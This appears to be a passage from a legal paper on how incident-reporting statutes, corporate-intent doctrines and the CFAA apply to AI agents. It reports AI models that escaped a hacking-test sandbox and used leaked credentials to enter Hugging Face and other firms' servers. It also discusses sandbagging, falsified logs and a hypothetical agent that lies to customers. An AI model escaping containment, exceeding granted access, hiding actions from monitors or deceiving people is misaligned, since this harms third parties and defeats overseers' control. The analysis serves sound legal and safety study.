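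New York and Illinois have copied this wording almost exactly. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

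The laws differ mainly in their deadlines. Illinois gives developers 72 hours from when they learn facts that would support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. In New York, the 72 hours start either then or when the developer actually determines that an incident has occurred. California allows 15 days from when the developer "discovers" the incident. The difference matters most for the deception clause. An engineer may find a false log entry on Monday and spend a month working out whether the model produced it in order to hide something. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered an incident only at the end of that month, whereas in Illinois and New York the 72 hours might well have started on Monday.

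New York's act also provides that nothing in it prevents a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. This only preserves arguments that other law allows. But "factor" is broad enough for a developer to try blaming the model's own unpredictability, an argument that California's AB 316 has partly ruled out in civil cases.

### "If committed by a human"

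The crimes in the catastrophic-risk definition are murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretences. A model cannot commit any of them in law, so the drafters covered conduct that would be one of these crimes "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This avoids arguments about whether software can be a legal person or perform an "act". It also lets the legislature use existing crimes instead of inventing new offences for machines.

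The weakness of imagining a human in an AI agent's place is that these crimes depend partly on what the human knew or wanted, which the comparison does not settle. Suppose an AI agent that manages a factory's ventilation turns off the fans to meet an energy target, and sixty workers suffocate. If a human operator did the same thing knowing that the workers were inside and would die, he committed murder. If he believed that the building was empty, he may have committed involuntary manslaughter, which is not on the list, or no crime at all. Theft by false pretences has the same problem, because someone who makes a false statement but believes it does not commit fraud.

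A court could fill the gap in at least three ways. It could ignore the mental element and count any killing, but that would read the statute as if it said only "causes death". It could infer an intention from the agent's behaviour, as jurors do with people. Or it could assume that the imaginary human had the same information and instructions as the agent. If the agent's context included sensor readings showing sixty people in the building, the imaginary human would have known about them. This last approach seems the most workable, because investigators can recover the instructions and sensor readings, but it relies on the large assumption that information in the context counts as knowledge.

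None of the three statutes specifies which reading applies. The omission would be serious in a criminal charge, but it matters less here because the phrase helps define the risks that a developer must assess and manage. A sensible developer will plan for mass deaths whether or not they would be murder. The omission matters more after a disaster, when the developer has to decide whether a reportable catastrophic risk has materialised. The difficulty does not arise for cyberattacks, because the drafters listed them separately, outside the comparison with a human. But the California and New York acts do not define "cyberattack", so it remains unclear whether the term requires a hostile purpose.

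The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission published in July 2025, contains a different version of the device. The code is voluntary, but a company can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Developers of the most powerful models should consider several tendencies, including "lawlessness", which the code describes as acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that people in a similar position would have. An evaluator can assess this without deciding whether the model had a guilty mind. The standard is close to the one Ayres and Balkin propose, but it guides testing before any harm occurs.

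### The July 2026 incident under SB 53

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a hacking test had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 did not require the company to notify the state, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

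Neither reason applies to the deception clause. That clause requires behaviour that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, but no injury or actual catastrophe. An autonomous attack on another company by models that have escaped their controls arguably demonstrates such a risk. The exclusion for evaluations is also narrower than KQED's account suggests, because it applies to tests "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability and, as KQED put it, the models "were not told to leave the building". OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with the usual safety filters switched off encourages models to try to defeat controls generally, but the text favours the narrower reading.

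KQED may still have reached the right result, because the clause covers only "deceptive" techniques, and only those used against the developer. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software packages. Exploiting the flaw defeated a control but didn't necessarily involve telling anyone anything false. The models also used stolen credentials, and logging in as someone else looks more like deception. But when they did this at Hugging Face, the victim was another company. Falsified logs or traffic disguised as ordinary downloads would make a much stronger case for deception, but KQED's report describes neither.

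An earlier version of the bill would probably have covered the incident. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* says that late amendments added the requirement of death or bodily injury to the items on stolen weights and loss of control. Without that requirement, the developer would only have needed to determine whether it had lost control of a frontier model, and the answer in July would have been fairly clear.

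SB 53 does address such events through other, slower requirements. Large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. "Circumventing" describes what happened in July better than "deceiving" does. But a summary of a risk assessment is a poor substitute for a prompt report that a model has attacked another company.

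### Losing control and pursuing the wrong goal

The EU code of practice defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception and power-seeking as possible causes, so nobody has to prove them to establish the risk. The code also counts the theft of a model's weights as an incident whether an intruder or the model itself copies them.

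The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Latta of Ohio offered in June, takes the same approach. It would let companies share information about AI security risks without breaking antitrust law. One such risk is that a system could "substantially reduce the ability" of a developer, user, auditor or government to monitor, contain or disable it. The text gives "deceptive, evasive, or malicious activity" as an example of how this might happen. A lawyer could use a failed shutdown test to prove the reduced ability, without having to prove that the system's activity was deceptive, evasive or malicious.

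The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Lieu and Moran announced on 23 July, depends on goals instead. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and to report certain incidents, and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown. Companies that defied such an order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). It was still a bill on 6 August, when Lieu called for its passage by the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

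Under the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs when a system pursues a goal that is "not a goal intended by the developer or operator". This requires proof of what the developer or operator intended, which is an ordinary question about people that emails, design documents and instructions can answer. It also requires proof of the system's goal, which is a question about functional intent. If an operator deliberately sends an agent to attack a hospital, the definition does not apply because the operator intended the goal, although the attack might be a crime.

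Courtney Rozen of Reuters described the scenario as a risky action that the developer did not intend, but the bill refers to a "goal" rather than an action, and the difference could be decisive. In July, the models were apparently trying to obtain the answers to their test. OpenAI wanted them to do well on the test, but not by breaking into another company. If the goal was "pass the test", the models pursued an intended goal by terrible means, but nobody at OpenAI intended the goal if it was "get the answers from Hugging Face". The bill does not specify how broadly to describe a goal, and almost any result is possible if each side can choose its own description. The bill lists subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism as an example of a loss-of-control scenario, which helps the government. But grammatically, the examples illustrate the pursuit of an unintended goal and do not replace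 that requirement.

Another obstacle is that the definition applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. OpenAI was running a structured test. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the models left the controlled environment, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or limit it to a controlled environment. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The sponsors later cited the incident as an example of what the bill was for, but its current wording might not cover it.

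Testing exclusions have a good purpose, because a developer that must report every alarming result has a reason to test less. SB 53's exclusion fits this purpose better than the bill's because it is limited to tests designed to elicit the behaviour in question. The AI Act goes further than either in one respect. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for real-world testing. That exception is hard to apply when a model escapes from a laboratory test onto the internet, since nobody planned a real-world test.

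One of the bill's other triggers covers unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. Applying it requires no finding about the system's goals. Another covers a system's concealment of its "capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Investigators can prove a hidden action by comparing the system's records with what happened, and a hidden capability by testing. To prove a hidden intention, they would first have to show that the system had an intention, a term the bill does not define.

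### Rewriting the deception clause

SB 53's deception clause can be simplified into a purely agentive rule:

> A developer must report any event in which a frontier model misleads the developer in order to escape its controls or monitoring.

A mechanistic version might be:

> A developer must report any event in which a system running a frontier model operates outside the limits the developer has set, or in which the developer's monitoring records do not accurately show what the system did.

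Here is how the two drafts would treat four events:

| Event | Agentive draft | Mechanistic draft |
|---|---|---|
| A model exploits a software flaw and reaches the internet | Probably missed, because it misled nobody | Caught |
| A model deletes a file and writes in the log that the file is intact | Caught, if someone can show that the entry served to hide the deletion | Caught, whatever the reason for the entry |
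| A full disk destroys an hour of monitoring records | Missed, as it should be | Caught, though nothing dangerous happened |
| A model deliberately gives wrong answers on a test of dangerous skills, and the developer relaxes its controls | Caught, if someone can prove the purpose | Missed, because the model stayed within its limits and the records are accurate |

A drafter could easily fix the false alarm in the third row by requiring a report only when the missing records cover a certain length of time or when the system had access to something important. The behaviour in the fourth row, which engineers call sandbagging, is harder to address because the reason for the wrong answers is what makes it dangerous. The mechanistic draft could require a report whenever a model performs much worse on a safety test than on similar tasks. That would catch some sandbagging, but also many models that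 are simply inconsistent.

Each draft also gives developers an unwanted incentive. Under the mechanistic draft, a developer that sets few limits will have few events to report, so a regulator would need to prescribe a minimum set of limits, such as no unapproved internet access and no changes to logs. Under the agentive draft, a developer can avoid finding a deception by not investigating why a log entry was false. The "reasonable belief" test in New York and Illinois reduces this second problem, because the deadline can start before the developer has decided what the model was trying to do.

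## Attributing intent and knowledge to a company

The "reasonable belief" test in New York and Illinois applies to developers, which are companies and so have no beliefs of their own. Courts have dealt with this problem for more than a century, mostly by attributing a person's state of mind to the company. That is difficult when an AI agent took the harmful action and no employee knew.

With a few more facts, the heater case can show where each rule fails. Suppose it is a crime for a company to knowingly give customers false safety information. Over four months, the retailer's agent tells 300 customers that nobody else has reported overheating. A warehouse clerk has entered fourteen such reports in the company's records. The head of customer service set the refund target, saw refunds fall by half and renewed the target without asking why. An engineer connected the agent to the records and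 moved on to other work. None of them has read the agent's messages, so nobody at the company knows that customers are getting false information.

### Borrowing an employee's state of mind

American federal law attributes intent and knowledge to companies through respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for paying illegal rebates on sugar shipments. A manager had arranged the rebates, and the Court treated his knowledge and purpose as the railway's own. The Court also rejected the older doctrine that corporations could not commit crimes, as Mukherjee and Chang note. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, describes the modern rule, under which a company is responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their employment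 and for its benefit. The company is responsible even if the employee is quite junior and it took good precautions.

The rule is broad, but it applies only if an employee committed the offence with the required guilty mind. The warehouse clerk knew about the reports but told customers nothing. The AI agent told customers something false, but it isn't an employee, and the law doesn't recognise it as having a state of mind that could be attributed to the retailer. A company can therefore reduce its risk of criminal liability by automating a job, even if the software does the job worse.

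### Adding up what employees know

A federal appeals court went further in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them, even if no single employee knew all of it. The appeals court approved, reasoning that a company should not be able to plead ignorance just because its employees' knowledge is divided along with their work.

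Collective knowledge combines what people know, which seems to help in the heater case. The clerk knew about the fourteen reports, and the engineer knew that the agent could search them. But no employee knew that the agent was denying them, because only software had handled the messages. To fill that gap, a court would have to treat the stored messages themselves as known to the company, which is a separate question about chat logs and safety flags.

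Critics doubt that a company's knowledge can be established by adding up what its employees know, even when those employees are human. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that lawyers had built too much on one jury instruction in *Bank of New England*, a case better understood as wilful blindness. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government prove knowledge this way under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for public money, because it thought this would allow a looser kind of constructive knowledge than the act did. Intent is even harder to establish by this method. Three employees may each know an innocent fact, and the facts may look damning together, but that does not amount to a plan. The offence in *Bank of New England* also required wilfulness, and for that the court relied on the bank's indifference to its reporting duties.

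### Looking near the top

English courts traditionally attributed to a company only the intent and knowledge of the people who direct it. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price, because the shop manager had not noticed that the reduced packs had run out. The House of Lords held that a shop manager was too junior to be identified with the company, so Tesco could blame him as "another person" and escape conviction. This identification rule favours large companies, because their directors rarely do the day-to-day work.

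In *Meridian* (1995), the Privy Council took a more flexible approach. An investment manager had bought a large stake in a New Zealand company for his employer without telling the board, and the employer had a duty to disclose the purchase. Lord Hoffmann said that a court should ask whose knowledge was meant to count as the company's under the particular statute. For a duty to disclose share purchases, it was the knowledge of the person who bought the shares, even if the board did not know about the purchase.

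In 2023 Parliament also made a company guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager commits it while acting within his authority. Parliament has since extended this test to other offences, although Slabe still considers the English position narrower than the American one.

The head of customer service may well be a senior manager, but he did not know about the false messages. Letting more people count as the company makes no difference if none of them has the guilty knowledge. *Meridian* gives a court slightly more scope to attribute knowledge to the company. The court could reason that a law on safety information would be useless if companies could avoid it by automating their replies. But the answer to Lord Hoffmann's question in that case was a human being, and a court that gave software as the answer would be making new law.

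Australia's federal Criminal Code of 1995 depends less on individuals. A prosecutor can prove a company's fault by showing that its culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the offence. Culture includes attitudes, policies and practices, so a refund target that nobody questioned would be relevant evidence. But culture can establish only the mental part of the crime. The physical part depends on the conduct of an employee, agent or officer, and a court may well decide that "agent" means a person. Investigators would also find very little culture to examine in a company with five employees and 400 AI agents.

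### Reading a company's intention from its systems

The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant has proposed a way to establish a company's intention without finding a guilty employee, called "systems intentionality" (Bant 2025, *Rethinking Corporate Groups*). On Bant's account, a company lacks a natural mind, so it acts on purpose by adopting systems, which can include a board of directors, a sales procedure, a bonus scheme or a piece of software. These systems both reveal the company's intention and constitute it. A court can therefore interpret the system itself, instead of inferring a hidden mental state from conduct as it would with a human defendant.

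Bant explains the model with a cook who follows a recipe. Anyone watching can tell that the cook means to bake a cake, even if a food processor beats the eggs or a helper maliciously adds the flour, wrongly believing that it will ruin the cake. As long as the steps follow the recipe, the cook's intention is clear and the helper's private thoughts are irrelevant.

Running a system is always deliberate in a general sense, because systems exist to coordinate conduct towards some end. Whether the company also intended a specific result depends on the system's features, judged objectively. Bant would presume that the company knows the features the system needs to work, since otherwise the system would succeed only by luck. A company that claims an accident or mistake has to prove it.

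Bant holds that a company acts through its automated systems, and does not treat the software as an autonomous agent. Bant thinks it makes little sense to search for a person at fault when a system is automated. The system's settings and parameters show what the company was trying to achieve. Suppose a cook claims to be following a cake recipe but produces pancakes. That could be a mistake once, but if it happens every time and the cook changes nothing, the recipe is for pancakes. A court should therefore look at what a system leaves out, its default settings and how the company responds when something goes wrong.

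In the heater case, the evidence would be the refund target, the lack of any check on the messages, and the decision to renew the target after refunds had halved. These show an intention to keep refunds low. It is less clear that they show knowledge of the false statements. That depends on whether the system's "terms" are the instructions that people wrote, which would make the denials a malfunction, or what the system did day after day, which would make them part of how it worked. Bant favours the second reading. The retailer could probably prove a mistake after three messages, but would have trouble doing so after 300.

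The presumption of knowledge fits AI less well. Bant argues that a system works either because the company knows its critical features or because the company is lucky. Training adds a third possibility, because a model can become good at reducing refunds by a method that nobody chose or noticed. Its success would then be neither luck nor evidence of the company's knowledge. This objection is weaker against the argument from repetition, because a company can notice and correct what a system keeps doing even if it cannot explain how the system does it.

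### *Productivity Partners*

The High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024) concerned a college whose students paid for vocational courses with government loans. The college removed two safeguards from its enrolment process, despite the known risk that people who were unsuitable or did not realise what they were signing would still be enrolled when the fees fell due. According to Shepparton News (2024), recruiters had complained that the safeguards cost them money. Many disadvantaged students owed large sums for courses they never started, while the college's profits rose from $326,000 to $18.9 million.

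All seven judges found that the college had acted unconscionably, which Australian consumer law forbids. Two of them, Justices Michelle Gordon and James Edelman, used reasoning like Bant's to find that it had done so knowingly and intentionally. Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems. Bant considers it arguable that two more judges endorsed Gordon's analysis. In *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, an email to other scholars two days after the judgment, Bant (2024) suggested that the reasoning could apply across civil and criminal law. The case was civil, so it remains to be seen whether the reasoning will extend to criminal law.

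The two judges described the model slightly differently. Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of senior people, and expressly included automated processes. Gordon accepted that a system can also develop as an informal practice. Bant prefers Gordon's version, because under Edelman's the executives could plead ignorance of abuses they had allowed to develop. The difference may matter less for AI agents, because somebody senior usually approves the purchase of an agent. The argument will be about whether the agent's false messages "arise out of" the approved system.

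A larger limitation of the case as a precedent for AI is that the people running the college knew about the risks. The court also held the college's acting chief executive liable as someone "knowingly concerned" in the wrongdoing, so it did not have to find a company guilty when all its employees were innocent. The model has nevertheless begun to spread. *Totoev Pty Ltd v Melbourne Water Corporation* (2026), published by Bant's own university, the University of Western Australia, reports that the Supreme Court of Victoria approved the model in April 2026 as a way to prove a public body's state of mind.

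### Treating the algorithm as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, would keep respondeat superior but change what counts as an employee. If a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct would count as the company's. Courts would infer a guilty mind from patterns of harmful conduct. In the heater case, 300 false statements that all saved the retailer money would be a fairly clear pattern.

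Slabe calls this "an elegant repair" but raises several objections. One is that the rule would ignore the company's safeguards, so a careful retailer would be as guilty as a reckless one. This is equally true of respondeat superior for human employees. A stronger objection is that a pattern may be hard to prove, and Slabe cites the research group METR on how complex and expensive such an investigation would be. A single catastrophic act may also leave no pattern.

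Slabe would instead create a new offence, partly in response to the July break-in at Hugging Face, where the intent requirement in computer-crime law is a separate obstacle to prosecution. The prosecution would have to prove that the defendant had developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a certain threshold. The company would then be convicted unless it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe models this on a British offence of failing to prevent fraud and describes it as negligence with the burden of proof reversed. As worded, the offence would not cover the retailer if it had bought its agent from someone else, because it would have deployed the system without developing it.

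### Contracts that no human read

Contract law dealt with unsupervised software long before chatbots existed. Two American statutes, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the federal E-SIGN Act, recognise contracts made by "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without human review. According to Gervais and Nay, the decision to deploy the program supplies the necessary intent. If the retailer's agent offers a small voucher to settle a complaint and the customer accepts, the retailer cannot escape the deal by arguing that no employee saw it. But this rule only establishes that a contract exists. It doesn't settle what the retailer knew, which matters if the customer later tries to undo the contract on the ground that the retailer knew she was mistaken.

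The Singapore Court of Appeal faced that question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 traded automatically on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. B2C2's programmer, Mr Boonen, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate, for moments when the exchange had almost no other orders. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems emptied the order book and caused Quoine's software to buy ether for two customers at the best available price, which was B2C2's fallback. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

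Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 knew the buyers were mistaken. The majority found no mistake about the terms, since both programs had worked as designed. The buyers had only been wrong to assume that the exchange would not fail. That nearly decided the case, but the judges also considered knowledge in case they were wrong, and held that the relevant state of mind was that of the programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept this price, and whether he was trying to exploit that. B2C2 won because Boonen had set the price mainly to protect it if something unexpected happened, and had not foreseen the chain of failures.

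Lord Mance dissented, describing computers as "outworkers, not overlords". He objected that the majority's test required a programmer to predict the future and left out the market circumstances that courts normally consider. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what was happening that night. B2C2 had recognised the problem the next morning, when Boonen sent Quoine an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown".

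An advantage of Mance's test is that it works for any kind of software, because it doesn't depend on who wrote what. The majority reasonably answered that both sides had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms. Mance also compared his approach to the law on dishonesty, but the comparison is imperfect. In dishonesty cases, a court first establishes what the defendant actually knew and then applies an objective standard to it. Mance would have the court suppose that knowledge instead. This may be fair when the remedy is to reverse a windfall, but it would be a dangerous basis for a criminal conviction.

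### When nobody wrote the behaviour

The majority in *Quoine* limited its test to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Such a program can generally do only what it was programmed to do, so a court can infer the programmer's state of mind from the output. The trial judge had warned that the law would need to develop for a computer that could be said "to have a mind of its own".

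What matters is whether a person chose the behaviour, so determinism is probably the wrong test. An engineer can make the heater agent give identical answers to identical prompts by switching off the random choice of tokens, but nobody will have decided that it should deny the reports. It is also unclear who would count as the programmer. The developer's engineers trained the model but have never heard of this heater. The head of customer service chose the refund target but wrote no code. The retailer's engineer connected the records but didn't know about the denials.

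Two parts of the test can still apply. The court required the programmer to foresee only the type of mistake, not the exact one. It also counted what "the person running the algorithm" learned later, up to the time of the contract. So if a company discovers that its purchasing agent tends to accept prices with a missing digit, and leaves it running to profit from them, the company has the necessary knowledge of later mistakes of that kind. The test then depends on the operator's knowledge rather than the programmer's, which suits learned behaviour much better. The result is also close to Bant's. The weakness is that a company that never checks its agent may never learn of its mistakes.

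The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, adopted by the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) in 2024, attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution. The commission also discussed a rule that would determine a person's state of mind from the design of the system and the circumstances of its use, but dropped it because legal requirements vary so much, and left the question to judges. An optional article prevents a party from relying on an action if that party knew or should have known that the other could not reasonably have expected it. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

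UNCITRAL also avoided the word "decision" in an article that gives legal effect to an automated system's "action", so as not to imply that the system has a will of its own. By contrast, HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports that a British taskforce drafting a statement on AI harms defined AI as "technology that is autonomous".

The final version of that statement appeared in July 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises the statement's view that existing contract and tort principles will cover most cases and that English law is flexible enough for the rest. But *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues) considers only "non-deliberate" harms. This leaves out fraud and assumes that one can tell which harms are deliberate. In the heater case, the parties would dispute whether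 the harm was deliberate. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had raised the problem of mental elements in a discussion paper in July 2025 but made no proposals.

Here is how the retailer would fare under each rule:

| Rule | Where the state of mind comes from | Does the retailer "know"? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | One employee | No | A clerk who knew of the reports approved a message denying them |
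| Collective knowledge | Several employees together | Probably not | Any employee read the denials |
| Identification and senior-manager rules | Someone near the top | No | The head of customer service learned of the denials and let them continue |
| Corporate culture | Policies and practices | Possibly, if the agent's act counts as the company's | Staff had raised concerns, and managers had acted on them |
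| Systems intentionality | The system as the company runs it | Arguably, by the fourth month | The retailer corrected the agent after the first complaint |
| Diamantis's proposal | The pattern of the agent's conduct | Probably | The errors were random and often cost the retailer money |
| *Quoine*, majority | The programmer, or whoever runs the program | No | The engineer found out and left the agent running |
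| *Quoine*, dissent | A reasonable person told the facts | Yes, but only for undoing a contract | The records were ambiguous |
| Electronic-agent and UNCITRAL rules | Nobody | No answer, though the messages are the retailer's | Another law supplied a rule on knowledge |

Under four of these rules, the retailer is safe largely because nobody read the messages, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to keep leaving them unread.

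## Applying an intent requirement when an AI agent breaks into a computer

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI didn't connect the break-in to its own models until more than a week later. A person who did what the models did would probably face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking statute, which Congress passed in 1986 with human intruders in mind. To convict OpenAI, a prosecutor would have to show that the company intended the break-in.

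### The facts that bear on intent

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit software flaws and retrieve a hidden answer. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had left off the safeguards it uses in public products because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. It had given the models no direct internet access, and nobody had told them to look for the test's solutions in Hugging Face's production systems.

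Two details in OpenAI's August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), could matter in court. First, in late May an internal team had seen an agent getting internet access it was not supposed to have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp how serious the behaviour was, and the tests resumed. Second, in one reasoning trace, an agent described using a leaked credential against Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly outside the intended scope of the task, but the agents carried on.

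Other companies then made their own disclosures. Anthropic reviewed its test records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that Anthropic blamed a "misconfiguration" that left test environments connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. AP's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that Meta gave a similar explanation for a model that hacked another company, and that Google made a similar disclosure.

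OpenAI's engineers knew that the test environment had a restricted link to the outside and chose to run the models with fewer safeguards, whereas Anthropic's engineers apparently thought there was no live connection. This makes it harder to argue that Anthropic's engineers consciously took a risk.

### What the statute requires

The CFAA contains several offences, and they combine mental states in different ways. Here are the four most relevant to a break-in by an AI agent:

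| Section 1030 | What the defendant does | Mental state for that act | Mental state for the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information | Intent | None, as no damage is necessary |
| (a)(5)(A) | Causes the transmission of a program or command that does damage | Knowledge | Intent |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accesses a computer without authorisation and does damage | Intent | Recklessness |
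| (a)(5)(C) | Accesses a computer without authorisation and does damage that costs somebody money | Intent | None |

Every offence in the table that involves access requires the access to be intentional. The only other offence, (a)(5)(A), requires intent to cause damage, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there intended any.

"Without authorization" is the easiest element to prove against the intruder in this case. Hugging Face publishes a great deal of material that anyone may download, and a model that fetched only that would be unlikely to break the law. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization". The agents, however, entered production servers, which are not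 open to the public. Some of the credentials they used were exposed on the internet, but finding a credential does not give anyone permission to use it.

When an AI agent breaks into a computer, it is hard to establish who knew that the access was unauthorised. Under the Justice Department's charging policy, prosecutors are not to bring such a case unless the defendant "knew of the facts" that made the access unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) overstates the legal force of this requirement by describing a version of it as something "the law specifies". The policy guides federal prosecutors but does not bind judges or private claimants, and the department can change it without asking Congress.

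The policy requires a person to know the facts that make her access unauthorised, but she need not know the law. Suppose a company dismisses a bookkeeper on Friday and cancels her permission to use its accounts, but forgets to tell her. If she logs in on Saturday, she does so intentionally but without knowing that her permission has been cancelled. If her manager had told her, believing that former employees were legally entitled to finish their work would not help her.

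In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models were inside another company's production servers and were using other people's credentials. OpenAI says none of its staff knew this at the time, though both facts appear in the agents' reasoning traces. A prosecutor who could treat those traces as OpenAI's own awareness would have very good evidence, but courts have no settled rule for attributing a program's information to a company.

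### The recklessness theory

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prosecutor could avoid having to prove that OpenAI wanted a break-in by using section 1030(a)(5)(B), which has a "built-in recklessness standard". The prosecutor could argue that OpenAI disregarded a known risk when it gave highly capable models the task of exploiting software, switched off their safeguards and left them a restricted route to the internet.

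That may well describe recklessness, but the statute requires recklessness about the damage an intentional break-in causes. In GovInfo's official text, the offence applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". For example, a student might break into his school's server to read an exam paper and carelessly crash it. He intended to get in, and he was reckless about the damage. Recklessness makes an intentional break-in more serious, but it cannot replace the intention to get in. If OpenAI was reckless, it was reckless about whether a break-in would happen, and section 1030(a)(5)(B) does not cover that.

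The prosecutor would also have to prove damage, which the CFAA defines as impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Copying test solutions does not alter or remove them, so proving damage would depend on what the agents changed on Hugging Face's servers.

A prosecutor probably could not take the missing intent from the test. OpenAI wanted its models to break into something, but the intended targets were practice systems that it was free to attack. Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another, as when a man shoots at his rival and kills a bystander, but that works because shooting at the rival was already a crime. A man at a firing range who misses the target and hits a passer-by has no criminal intent to transfer, although he may have been reckless.

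Cohen and colleagues also cite two cases in which software did more harm than its author or sender wanted. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student, Robert Morris, had released a self-copying program in 1988 that spread through university, government and military computers and made many of them crash. Morris argued that he had not meant to cause damage. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the statute, as it then stood, required him to intend the access but not the damage. He was guilty even though the program spread from one computer to the next without further instructions from him.

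*Morris* is useful to a prosecutor because it shows that a person can intentionally access computers through a program he no longer controls. But Morris had written his program to get into other people's computers, and it did so more aggressively than he had planned. OpenAI's position is closer to that of an engineer who writes a self-copying program for a sealed laboratory network and loses control of it when it escapes through a connection he thought was safe. *Morris* does not settle whether that engineer intentionally accessed anything outside the laboratory.

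In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a car owner sued over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a vehicle's system. A federal court in Georgia held that the owner had adequately alleged the intent that the CFAA requires. This is weaker authority than a conviction because the court did not decide whether the allegations were true. Porsche had also meant to send the update to its customers' cars. Like *Morris*, the case helps when somebody intends the access but does not expect the damage, whereas in July nobody seems to have expected the access itself.

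The answer would probably change if an employee had learned where the agents were and left them running, because the company could hardly call the access from then on an accident. The observation in late May doesn't show that kind of knowledge. The agent had reached the internet, but OpenAI's account doesn't show that anyone had seen it break into another organisation. A prosecutor might call the failure to investigate further wilful blindness, but would have to show that somebody suspected a break-in and avoided confirming it. OpenAI instead describes a warning that the right people did not know was important.

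### Suing under the same statute

Section 1030(g) allows anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation to sue. A claimant has a lower burden of proof than a prosecutor and is not bound by the Justice Department's policy. Claimants must usually show a loss of at least $5,000, which Hugging Face could presumably do by counting the cost of its investigation.

Cohen and colleagues think this lets claimants seek damages based on recklessness or foreseeability. But the claimant still has to prove a violation, and therefore intentional access. The subsection also excludes claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. A victim who wants to argue that OpenAI built or tested its models carelessly would do better with an ordinary negligence claim under state law.

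### Who "accesses" a computer through an agent

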